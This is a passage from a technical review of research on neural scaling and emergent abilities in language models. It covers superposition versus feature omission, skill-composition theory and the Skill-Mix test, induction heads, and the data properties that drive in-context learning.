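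Finally, Huang and colleagues measured interference. They picked the neurons in the first layer that mattered most for the comparison task and calculated how the weights of those neurons should change to improve performance on that task. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the gradients during training, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

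In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text was almost exactly perpendicular to the task direction, with a similarity of 0.00008 ± 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 and varied widely from batch to batch, so training on ordinary text kept changing the neurons the task depended on. For whole batches that contained task examples, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in a 300-million-parameter model.

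This is the weakest part of the evidence. The similarity of 0.10 is positive, so on average the ordinary text pushed the small model's neurons slightly towards the task. The argument for interference therefore rests on the fluctuations. Random directions are also closer to perpendicular in higher-dimensional spaces, so similarities should shrink in any wider network, whether or not it has finished learning the common tasks. A more direct test would use existing methods from multi-task learning to remove the conflicting part of each gradient in a small model, then check whether the model learned the rare task.

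Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger language models, or tasks with more extreme frequencies. In their language model experiments, they varied only task frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. Even frequency is hard to measure for natural tasks, since the same task can appear in text in many forms.

### Crowding instead of omission

In the toy network, a small model's extra loss comes from features it leaves out. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore argue instead that language models store essentially all the features they need, and that the extra loss comes from overlap between the features' representations.

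A transformer represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a model can store many more than m features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few features are active at once and the network's non-linear steps can filter out weak interference from the overlap.

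The overlap explains why error should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. For two random directions in m dimensions, the average squared cosine of the angle between them is 1/m. If 50 other features of strength 1 are active, they add random noise with a variance of about 50/m to the reading of any one feature. This variance is 0.05 at a width of 1,000 and 0.025 at a width of 2,000.

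Unlike the quantization model, this account doesn't need feature frequencies to follow a power law. The exponent stays close to 1 for a wide range of frequency distributions and changes only when common features are far more frequent than rare ones.

Liu, Liu and Gore measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of open language models and inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models. Both values are near 1 but below it by about twice the stated uncertainty. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.30 in a separate toy model of superposition, so the prediction is only approximate even under controlled conditions.

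Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the argument to depth and training data. They propose that the loss of any large, well-trained language model follows

L = L₀ + c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

where ℓ is the number of layers, and the data and architecture affect mainly the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. Doubling both width and depth multiplies the number of parameters by eight and halves the last two terms, so loss should fall with model size at an exponent of 1/3. The exponents in the corrected fit, 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, are both close to this.

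This formula also implies that a much smaller model cannot match a larger one's loss, even with unlimited data. When a developer divides computation optimally between size and data, the two contribute equally to the larger model's excess loss. A model of the same shape with less than an eighth of the parameters has more than twice the size-related loss, which exceeds the larger model's total excess loss. But here the remaining loss comes from interference spread over all the features, so the smaller model need not fail to learn any particular task.

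However, a matching exponent doesn't establish the cause. To check for superposition in language models, Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token as a feature and examined the output layer, which holds one direction per token. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) objects that these measurements cover only that layer and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It suggests testing whether interference can predict how the loss changes when researchers vary the network's width or the features' frequencies.

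### Do the two accounts conflict?

They conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues' theorem sets a strict limit of N features because their toy network is linear. A non-linear network can store more features than it has neurons, so a real model of width 4 might keep part of the rare task in the earlier example. But superposition does not guarantee that a network stores everything.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found both omission and crowding in one non-linear toy model with 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. At small widths, the network stored more features than it had dimensions but dropped the rest entirely. It stored a growing share of the features as the width increased, until at a critical width it stored them all. The loss fell slowly with width below this critical width, and roughly in inverse proportion to the width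 above it.

Leaving out a feature costs the same at any width, whereas storing it adds interference, which is worse in a narrow network. Storing every feature is worthwhile only above a critical width of roughly

m* ∝ E log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. With 10,000 features and 50 active, E log(n/E) is about 265. When some features were more common than others, the network stored the rare ones last, as in Huang and colleagues' ranking, and the critical width was larger.

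At small widths, the network dropped some features even when all were equally common, so which ones it dropped must have depended on chance, such as its starting weights. This may be relevant to the runs in which Zhao and colleagues' equal-sized networks learned different things.

Nobody knows n or E for natural text, so the formula can't be used to determine whether a given language model is above its critical width. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka in which small models learned to imitate a larger one. If a small model was narrower than a critical width, its loss stopped improving because it had discarded features.

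The two accounts also rest on different measurements. Liu, Liu and Gore measured the average loss and counted tokens as features, while Huang and colleagues measured performance on rare tasks that hardly affect the average. A model that guesses on the comparison task has a loss of 0.69 nats on it, which adds less than 0.0000002 nats to the average loss when there is one example per batch. A model could therefore store every token and have a width exponent near 1, yet fail to learn thousands of tasks this rare.

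Researchers still disagree about why the average loss falls as models grow. If it falls mainly because larger models add rarer features, the scaling exponent should change when researchers train models on text with a different distribution of frequencies. If it falls mainly because features interfere less with each other, the exponent should stay near 1 over a wide range of distributions.

### Other advantages of size

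Huang and colleagues think competition between tasks is only part of the explanation. Another factor is expressivity, meaning which functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights. A task may need more layers than a small model has, in which case no change to the data would help. Their experiments provide little evidence about this, because all but the smallest of their language models had 16 layers and differed mainly in width.

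Larger models are also more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from the same number of examples. This seems to be the main advantage of size for the more common versions of the comparison task, where small models learned in the same way but more slowly.

Larger models may learn more tasks because a wide network is more likely to start with some neurons that happen to suit the task. Huang and colleagues cite work by Edelman and colleagues on this effect. If each neuron has a 1% chance of starting close enough to a useful feature, at least one will do so in 39% of networks with 50 neurons and in 99% of networks with 500. This could help explain why the share of successful runs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments kept rising long after the networks were large enough for the task. But those experiments varied the number of layers and attention heads, so they don't directly test this idea.

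## Can combined skills produce abilities absent from the training data?

People ask language models for things that probably no text contains, such as a limerick about tax law that commits a particular logical fallacy. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that competence on combinations of skills should improve almost as fast as competence on single skills. They take the scaling law as given and work out what a falling loss implies about skills, without analysing how training works.

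### The skill graph

Arora and Goyal picture language as a graph with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires that skill. In this small example, each tick stands for a line:

| Text | Pronouns | Cause and effect | Local politics | Simple physics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
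| A vase breaks because a cat pushed it | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| A mayor blames a bridge's collapse on heavy lorries | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The theory needs no list of the skills, but it makes four assumptions:

- each text requires k skills, drawn at random;
- multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text, and its average loss on them closely tracks its excess loss, the part above the minimum L₀;
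- the test texts come from the same source as the training texts, and there are far more possible texts than skills;
- excess loss falls with scale as the scaling law describes.

The first text in the table, a classic example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, illustrates the second assumption. A model that gives equal probability to the councillors and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats on the question of who feared violence. All of this loss is excess, because people have no doubt about the answer.

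A low average loss doesn't by itself guarantee competence on most skills, because the mistakes could be concentrated on some of them. Arora and Goyal prove that they can't be concentrated on too many. Suppose a model makes mistakes on a share θ of all texts. Then at least a share 1 − α of the skills have mistakes in no more than a share βθ of their texts, provided that

kθ · KL(αβ ‖ α) > H(θ)

where KL(q ‖ α) = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α)) and H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). The right side reflects how many ways there are to choose the texts with mistakes. The left side reflects how unlikely it is that the random lines from those texts lead so often to the same skills. When the left side is larger, almost certainly no choice of texts has this effect, so the result holds wherever the mistakes fall.

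| Texts with a mistake | Skills per text | Largest share of mistakes for at least 80% of skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8 | 31% |
| 10% | 16 | 24% |
| 5% | 8 | 16% |
| 5% | 16 | 13% |

These limits are conservative, because a mistake on a text counts against every skill the text requires. They also imply that a model learns more from complex texts, which require more skills, if the loss falls as fast on them as on simpler texts.

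Arora and Goyal extend the result to pairs of skills by joining the texts two at a time. Each joined text requires 2k skills, which form k random pairs. A joined text counts as wrong if either half is wrong, so the share of wrong texts roughly doubles. If the model's excess loss has halved, the two changes cancel out, and the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs.

Arora and Goyal estimate that increasing parameters and data tenfold halves the excess loss. A model competent on single skills should therefore be competent on pairs after one tenfold increase, on sets of four after two, and on sets of eight after three.

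### More combinations than text

As more skills are combined, the number of possible combinations soon exceeds what any training text could contain. A list of 1,000 skills has about 41 billion sets of four and 8 trillion sets of five. If a training text has 28 million documents that each require ten skills, each document contains 210 sets of four, so the whole text contains at most 14% of the possible sets. For sets of five, the limit is below 0.1%. A model that can handle most sets of five must therefore handle many that were absent from its training text.

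Arora and Goyal give the example of a model trained on 10 trillion tokens that is competent on most sets of eight skills drawn from a list of 10,000. Even if every token introduced a different set, the training text would contain fewer than one in a hundred trillion of the possible sets.

### What the scaling law already assumes

The theory assumes the scaling law, so it can't explain why the law holds. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) notes that Michaud and colleagues' quantization model works in the opposite direction, deriving a scaling law from separate skills.

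The same assumption already includes much of the generalisation. If texts draw their skills at random, most new texts contain combinations the model has never met, so a low loss on new text already means the model can usually handle them. The proof adds that the remaining mistakes can't badly affect its performance on a large share of the skills or combinations. It also allows the two skills of a pair to come from different halves of a joined text, which is easier than using both in one sentence.

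Arora and Goyal avoid the mechanics of training, which they consider too hard to analyse at present. They see their framework as a way to identify which new abilities should not be surprising. It predicts that skills will improve gradually rather than suddenly, with common skills improving first. It can't predict how fast a model will improve at mathematics or programming, because it doesn't specify how the loss falls on each kind of text.

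### The Skill-Mix test

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, directly tested whether chatbots can combine skills in *Skill-Mix* (2023). Each prompt gives the model k skills, drawn at random from a list of 101, and one of 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing or duelling. The skills include metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P"). The model must illustrate all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences on the topic. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, and the model may revise its first answer.

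One prompt asked for a text about duelling that used a metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a duellist who is as sure to win as an object is to fall, and who would blame any defeat on uneven ground. The researchers tried some four-skill prompts themselves and took over seven minutes on each.

The table shows how often each model earned full marks in the best of three attempts, with GPT-4 as the grader. A dash means that the researchers stopped testing the model because it was already doing badly.

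| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42% | 22% | 9% | 8% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 27% | 0% | 3% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 16% | 2% | 1% | – | – |
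| Tigerbot-70B-Chat | 6% | 0% | 1% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The three LLaMA-2 models had the same training data and methods, and their scores on pairs of skills rose with size, as the theory suggests. Size mattered less between model families. For example, Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did no better than LLaMA-2 with 70 billion.

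The scores depend heavily on the grader. When LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded its own answers, it gave full marks on 90% of the two-skill prompts, while GPT-4 gave the same answers full marks on 28%. Human grading was not clearly better, since in a small trial five researchers' grades differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's.

### Composition or recall?

Arora argues in a talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, that the size of the training data alone is enough to rule out the possibility that a model does well on Skill-Mix by reproducing similar text from its training. Critics call a model that does this a "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Quanta Magazine, in a January 2024 report on Arora and Goyal's theory, traces to a 2021 paper co-authored by the linguist Emily Bender.

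Yu and colleagues estimated how often a particular combination of k skills and a topic appears in training text. If each skill appears in a share p of sentences, each topic appears in a share q, and skills and topics occur independently, then a text of L sentences contains the combination p^k·q·L times on average. GPT-4's training data are secret, so the researchers used RedPajama, a public collection of text, to estimate that p is at most 0.0144, q at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. The average is then at most 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six, so the training text contains at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones.

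For the comparison, they excluded the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. GPT-4 still earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill prompts and 8% of the six-skill prompts. Therefore, at least two-fifths of its five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes involved combinations that were not in the training text.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Several rhetorical devices may occur together in speeches or in textbooks on argument. If combinations were ten times as common as the calculation assumes, the limit for five skills would rise to 70%, and GPT-4's score of 12% would not show that it had produced combinations absent from its training data. The limit for six skills would rise to only 1%, still well below GPT-4's score of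 8%. GPT-4 may also have trained on more text than RedPajama contains, which would raise both limits in proportion.

The training text probably contains many examples of each pair of skills, so even a new combination may consist of familiar parts. The calculation therefore rules out copying whole answers, but not assembling them from smaller pieces. It also leaves open whether a model works "without any reference to meaning", which was part of the original criticism.

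A stricter test controls which combinations a model sees. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned two smaller models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B, on texts that combined up to three skills. Some skills were held out of the combinations and appeared only on their own. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of more than three skills and on combinations of the held-out skills, and concluded that models can learn composition from examples. Recalling the fine-tuning texts can't explain success on the held-out skills, although either model could have seen similar combinations in pretraining.

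### When every part must work

A combined ability may appear late because it fails until the model has all its components. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a large or small circle or triangle in red or blue. The models trained on four of the eight combinations. These did not include a small blue triangle, which differed from every training image in at least two features.

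The models learned the training combinations first. Around the 20th pass through the data, they learned combinations that differed from a training example in one feature. Around the 40th pass, they suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle. Colour had held them back, because most training images were red and the models were slow to learn to produce blue.

Okawa and colleagues explain the delay with a simple formula. Suppose an ability needs n components, and at each training step a model has a probability p of learning each component it still lacks. After t steps, it has all of them with probability

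(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The table shows how many steps it takes to reach three levels of probability when p is 1%.

| Components | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

With one component, reaching 90% takes about 22 times as much training as reaching 10%. With 100 components, it takes less than twice as much, so the change looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis. However, having ten times as many components adds only about 150 to 230 steps to the waiting time. A model that keeps acquiring components could therefore gain a great many combined abilities in a fairly short stretch of training.

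Part of the jump in the image experiment comes from the scoring, as with exact-match tests. The researchers multiplied the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right. The average of the three probabilities rose more smoothly. But an image of a small red triangle is still the wrong image, so the product is the more relevant measure here.

The formula also assumes that a model with all the components can combine them, and Skill-Mix gives reason to doubt this. After fine-tuning on texts that each illustrated one skill, Mistral-7B earned full marks on 95% of single-skill prompts, but on only 43% with two skills, 10% with three and 3% with four. If combining skills added no difficulty and success on each skill were independent, the figures would be about 90%, 86% and 81%. Combining skills must therefore be difficult in itself, at least when the model has to fit them into only a few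 sentences.

Sometimes a model fails to combine skills because it is weak at one of them. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B was poor at two of the ten published Skill-Mix skills, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism. Training on 300 examples of either skill raised its accuracy on that skill but not on the other.

The image models also failed when the training examples didn't separate the features. In one set, size and colour always changed together, and models trained on it drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations didn't correct this. With photographs of faces, where the features were gender, hair colour and smiling, the order of learning was mostly as expected. The researchers attribute the one exception to an excess of women in the data. They warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models.

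### When enough pairs connect

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model can combine concepts in new ways once enough of the facts it knows link up. Suppose a model has read that a lawyer is tall, that a man is tall and that a man walks. It could infer that lawyers walk, because these facts form a chain from "lawyer" to "walk". The paper uses percolation theory to describe when such chains connect most of the concepts, whereas Brill used it to explain the sizes of clusters in data.

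Take |E| entities, such as lawyers and men, and |K| properties, such as being tall, and suppose that the model has seen a share p of all possible pairs. Each entity then has links to about p|K| properties, and each property has links to about p|E| entities. Going from an entity to its properties and on to their other entities therefore reaches about p²|E||K| entities. If this number is below 1, the chains soon end. If it is above 1, they keep growing and connect a large part of the graph. The threshold is

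p = √(1/(|E||K|))

or about √(|E||K|) pairs in all. For 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is only about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

Lubana and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Entities could take properties only from their own class, and each was linked to a random 15% of that class's properties. The model had to produce valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and write sentences that contained given words.

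The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its choice of verbs for the entities went from almost always wrong to perfect, and its scores on unscrambling and on using the given words jumped soon after. Its accuracy in choosing descriptive properties stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, then rose steadily to 30–35%. The researchers estimated that memorised pairs alone would have given about 15%, or 20% at best, so the model must have inferred pairs it had not seen.

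The theory predicts that if the number of entities stays the same, the number of steps before this improvement begins grows with the square root of the number of properties. The results agreed, with four times as many properties doubling the delay. The theory therefore gives a quantitative prediction of when an ability appears, based on the structure of the data.

But the prediction concerns how the transition moves, not when it happens. If memorised pairs could already account for a score of 15%, the model had probably seen far more than the 0.25% of pairs that the formula requires. The model may need to see a pair several times before the link becomes useful. The ability to unscramble descriptive sentences also appeared later than the theory predicts, with a delay that grew as |K|^1.5, so four times as many properties meant eight times the delay. When the researchers doubled the number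 of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for either exponent.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) analyses Arora and Goyal's skill graph in a similar way. It links two skills if they appear together in at least one text, and assumes that a model can compose skills that are connected by a path. If a share γ of skills belongs to the largest connected group, the probability that a model can do a task needing m skills is at least γ^m. In a large random graph, γ is close to zero when skills have fewer than one link on average. With an average of 1.2 links, γ is 31%, and the chance that all the skills for a four-skill task are in the group is about 1%. With three links, γ is 94% and the chance is 78%. The analysis therefore predicts a sharp threshold, which Arora and Goyal's own theory doesn't, but only by assuming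 that a path between skills is enough for a model to compose them.

### The order of learning in released models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of composition in the pretraining of real language models. They propose an "implicit curriculum", in which models learn skills in a stable order, with combined skills coming after their components. They tested this on saved copies of ten models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families. For most models, they used about 20 copies from the first trillion tokens of training.

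Their 91 tasks consist of 53 simple ones, such as copying a string, forming a plural or translating a word, and 38 composite ones. One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which combines adding "-ing" with writing in capitals. A model counted as having learned a task once it answered at least 80% of the questions exactly right.

The order was similar across models. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple pronouns came first, followed by changes of case, word forms, translation and finally harder or composite tasks. The orders for Amber and Crystal were very similar (0.87), although one had trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on much more code.

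This agreement depends on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached half of its own best score on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was 0.09. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score very early. But a fixed threshold partly measures how difficult a task is, so the correlation might be high because the same tasks are hard for all the models, even if they don't acquire the underlying skills in the same order. Tasks that a model never learned were also tied for last place, which raises the correlation if several models failed to learn the same tasks.

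The evidence that models learn composite tasks after their components is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite task no earlier than either component. In 19 cases they learned it before one component, and in three before both. Some of the expected order follows from arithmetic alone. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes both only 64% of the time, which is still below the threshold for the composite task.

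In all three cases where a model learned a composite task before both of its components, the task involved finding a first letter. The test of that skill alone used whole sentences, while the composite tests used single words, so the component may have been harder than the composite. The order in which a model learns tasks is weak evidence about composition if the components differ between tests.

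Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. They recorded the model's internal activity while it performed each task, found other tasks with similar activity and combined their learning curves. The predicted curves accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so the components' learning curves were not enough. The method needs a model that can already do the task, because it records activity only from correct answers. It can therefore reconstruct when an ability developed but can't forecast one that no model has yet.

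### What counts as a skill

These studies use the word "skill" for things as different as a metaphor, a colour, a link between words and a change of case. Arora and Goyal deliberately leave the term undefined. They count a mistake against every skill a text requires, so they do not have to say what a skill is or how skills combine. Their proof therefore applies to any list of skills that fits the assumptions, but nobody can check whether real texts draw on skills at random without first choosing a list.

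Nam and colleagues take the opposite approach in their work on parity tasks. They define each skill as an exact mathematical function and derive the scaling law instead of assuming it. But in their model, each example requires only one skill, and learning one has no effect on the others. These simplifications make the equations solvable, but they also exclude combinations of skills.

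## What does learning from examples in the prompt reveal about the theories?

In-context learning is easier to study than the composition of skills. Given a prompt with five English words, their French translations and a sixth English word, a language model will usually translate the sixth without any change to its weights. Pretraining isn't designed to produce this ability, but researchers know part of the circuit behind it and can produce it in small networks whose training data they control, so they have been able to test several theories on it.

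### The induction head

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, later, A again. Two attention heads in different layers can work together to make B the likely continuation:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of B now carries the information that A came before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token, A, with this information at every earlier position. It finds a match at B, attends to it and raises the probability of B.

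The method works for any A and B, even in a random string, so it is a rule rather than a stored table. An ordinary one-layer network can't use it, because the induction head needs the output of an earlier layer. Hoogland and colleagues matched the completion of this circuit to a rise in the local learning coefficient.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model is effectively choosing among a third fewer tokens at the 500th position than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in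 the same period, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved much.

Individual predictions changed as expected. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

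To test whether the heads caused the gain, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. They also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

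The causal evidence is weaker for larger models. Their feed-forward blocks may also contribute to in-context learning, which makes the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did no removal experiments on their full-scale models and had only about 15 saved copies per training run, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. The heads and the gain might also have a common cause, such as the network learning to combine heads across layers. Still, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random strings also matched words between English, French and German, so induction heads can do more than literal copying.

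### Gradual parts and a sudden score

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held parts of a network's internal activity fixed during training and identified three subcircuits that interact to produce the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that, in such controlled settings, many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually. Their contributions largely add together, and the total produces the jump.

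A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a head needs three parts, and its strength s is the product of how far each part has formed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight equally strong heads each add s to the score of token B, while a competing token has a fixed score of 4. The probability of B is then 1/(1 + e^(4 − 8s)).

| How far each part has formed | Strength of each head | Probability of B | Loss on B (nats) |
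| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 2% | 4.0 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 2% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 5% | 3.0 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 35% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 98% | 0.02 |

If the parts form at a constant rate, the probability barely changes in the first half of the period and makes most of its gain in the last quarter. The loss also falls late, so the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the jump.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer and proved that its training stays within 19 dimensions of parameter space. In their experiments, only three of these accounted for the formation of the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. Like the equations for deep linear networks, this result links when an ability appears to a measurable property of the task.

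### Data that make looking back useful

Transformers don't always learn in context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained networks on prompts with eight handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and a ninth character for the network to label. Every type of character kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore memorise the labels, which researchers call in-weights learning, or find a matching character in the prompt and copy its label. To measure in-context learning, the researchers used new characters and labelled them 0 or 1 at random in each prompt.

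In-context learning became stronger when more of the training prompts were "bursty", meaning that the ninth character's type had already appeared three times in the prompt. It also became stronger when the researchers raised the number of character types from 100 to 1,600. With 1,600 types, each one appears a sixteenth as often, so memorising the labels takes longer, but copying from the prompt works just as well. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many types. Natural text has both properties, since a surname may be rare overall but occur many times in one article.

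In most of these experiments, networks were good at either learning in context or recalling labels, but not both. They could do both when the frequency of a character type was inversely proportional to its rank, roughly as for words in natural language. The networks then memorised the most common types and used the prompt for new ones. When the frequencies were more skewed, in-context learning declined. Data alone were not enough, because recurrent networks, an older design, never learned in context from the same prompts.

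### How many tasks it takes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines when a network solves new tasks instead of recalling old ones. Each task was a list of eight weights, w. A prompt contained up to 16 examples of the form y = w·x + noise, where x was a list of eight random numbers, and the network had to predict each y from the examples before it. The researchers trained networks on a fixed collection of tasks and tested them on new ones.

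There are two ideal strategies. A network that has memorised the collection should weight each known w in proportion to

exp(−Σ(y − w·x)² / 2σ²)

where the sum covers the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, and then average the known tasks. This is the best possible strategy for the training tasks, but it does badly on new ones. Ridge regression instead estimates w from the examples in the prompt, and it is the best strategy for tasks drawn from the full range of possibilities.

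With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved as if it had memorised them. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks made the network rely more on recall. Above that threshold, it moved the network closer to ridge regression.

At the threshold, the network had trained on each task roughly 4,000 to 8,000 times, so the result wasn't simply due to too little training. Recalling the training tasks would also have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference from the training tasks alone can't explain the result.

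A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay also lowered the threshold. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled it, although a collection covering all possible tasks would have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, keep the Bayesian approach but apply it to the choice of strategy as well. They suppose that a network weighs how well each strategy fits the training data against how complex the strategy is. After t training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

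η = γt^(1−α)·ΔL − C

where ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with the memorising strategy than with the generalising one. C is the extra complexity of memorising:

C = log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

K_mem and K_gen are the lengths of the shortest programs that carry out the two strategies. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, so the researchers compressed the code and data for each strategy and used the file sizes as estimates. They found the constants α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the outputs of trained networks. The predicted output is an average of the two strategies' outputs, weighted by the odds.

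As in Watanabe's free-energy formula, complexity matters most at first, which here favours the generalising strategy. The balance tips when η reaches zero, at

t* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

A larger collection of tasks makes the program longer, which increases C. It also reduces the advantage of memorising, because the collection comes to resemble the full range of tasks. If α were 0.5, and a larger collection doubled C and halved ΔL, the switch would come 16 times later.

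Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on labelling items and on estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. With three fitted constants, it closely reproduced the networks' outputs, including under conditions left out of the fit. On average, across networks of different widths and prompts of different lengths, it accounted for 97% of the variation in linear regression. The average agreement was 0.92 for labelling, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. The time of the switch also grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted, although the last two switches they observed came later than the formula implied.

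The fitted penalty on complexity was smaller in wider networks, which would explain why they memorise more readily. This fits the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in their larger network. It also complicates the idea that larger models generalise better, since extra capacity can make a fixed set of tasks easier to memorise.

The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network four times as long and saw no change in its threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising in the urn task even with many training tasks, which suggests that the threshold partly depends on how long researchers train the network. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues is consistent with both results, because the predicted wait before the network memorises becomes practically endless when ΔL is close to zero.

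The formula works in settings where researchers know both strategies beforehand and can write each one down. It doesn't apply very early in training, before the two strategies describe the network well. It also assumes a preference for simplicity and a power law for the loss instead of deriving them.

### When in-context learning fades

Chan and colleagues trained their networks for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained similar networks for up to 50 million. In-context learning appeared and then faded, while the training loss kept falling and the networks slowly got better at recalling labels. Every training prompt contained a matching character, so copying from the prompt would have solved the whole task.

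Fading was slower with more types of character, and a moderate skew in their frequencies delayed it. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. A penalty on squared weights seemed to prevent fading. This would fit Varma and colleagues' account of grokking if a single copying method needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of labels.

The fading of in-context learning is a problem for any theory in which a network steadily accumulates abilities. In the quantization model, a network keeps everything it has learned as it learns more. To explain this fading, the model would have to allow a new quantum to replace an old one used for the same predictions.

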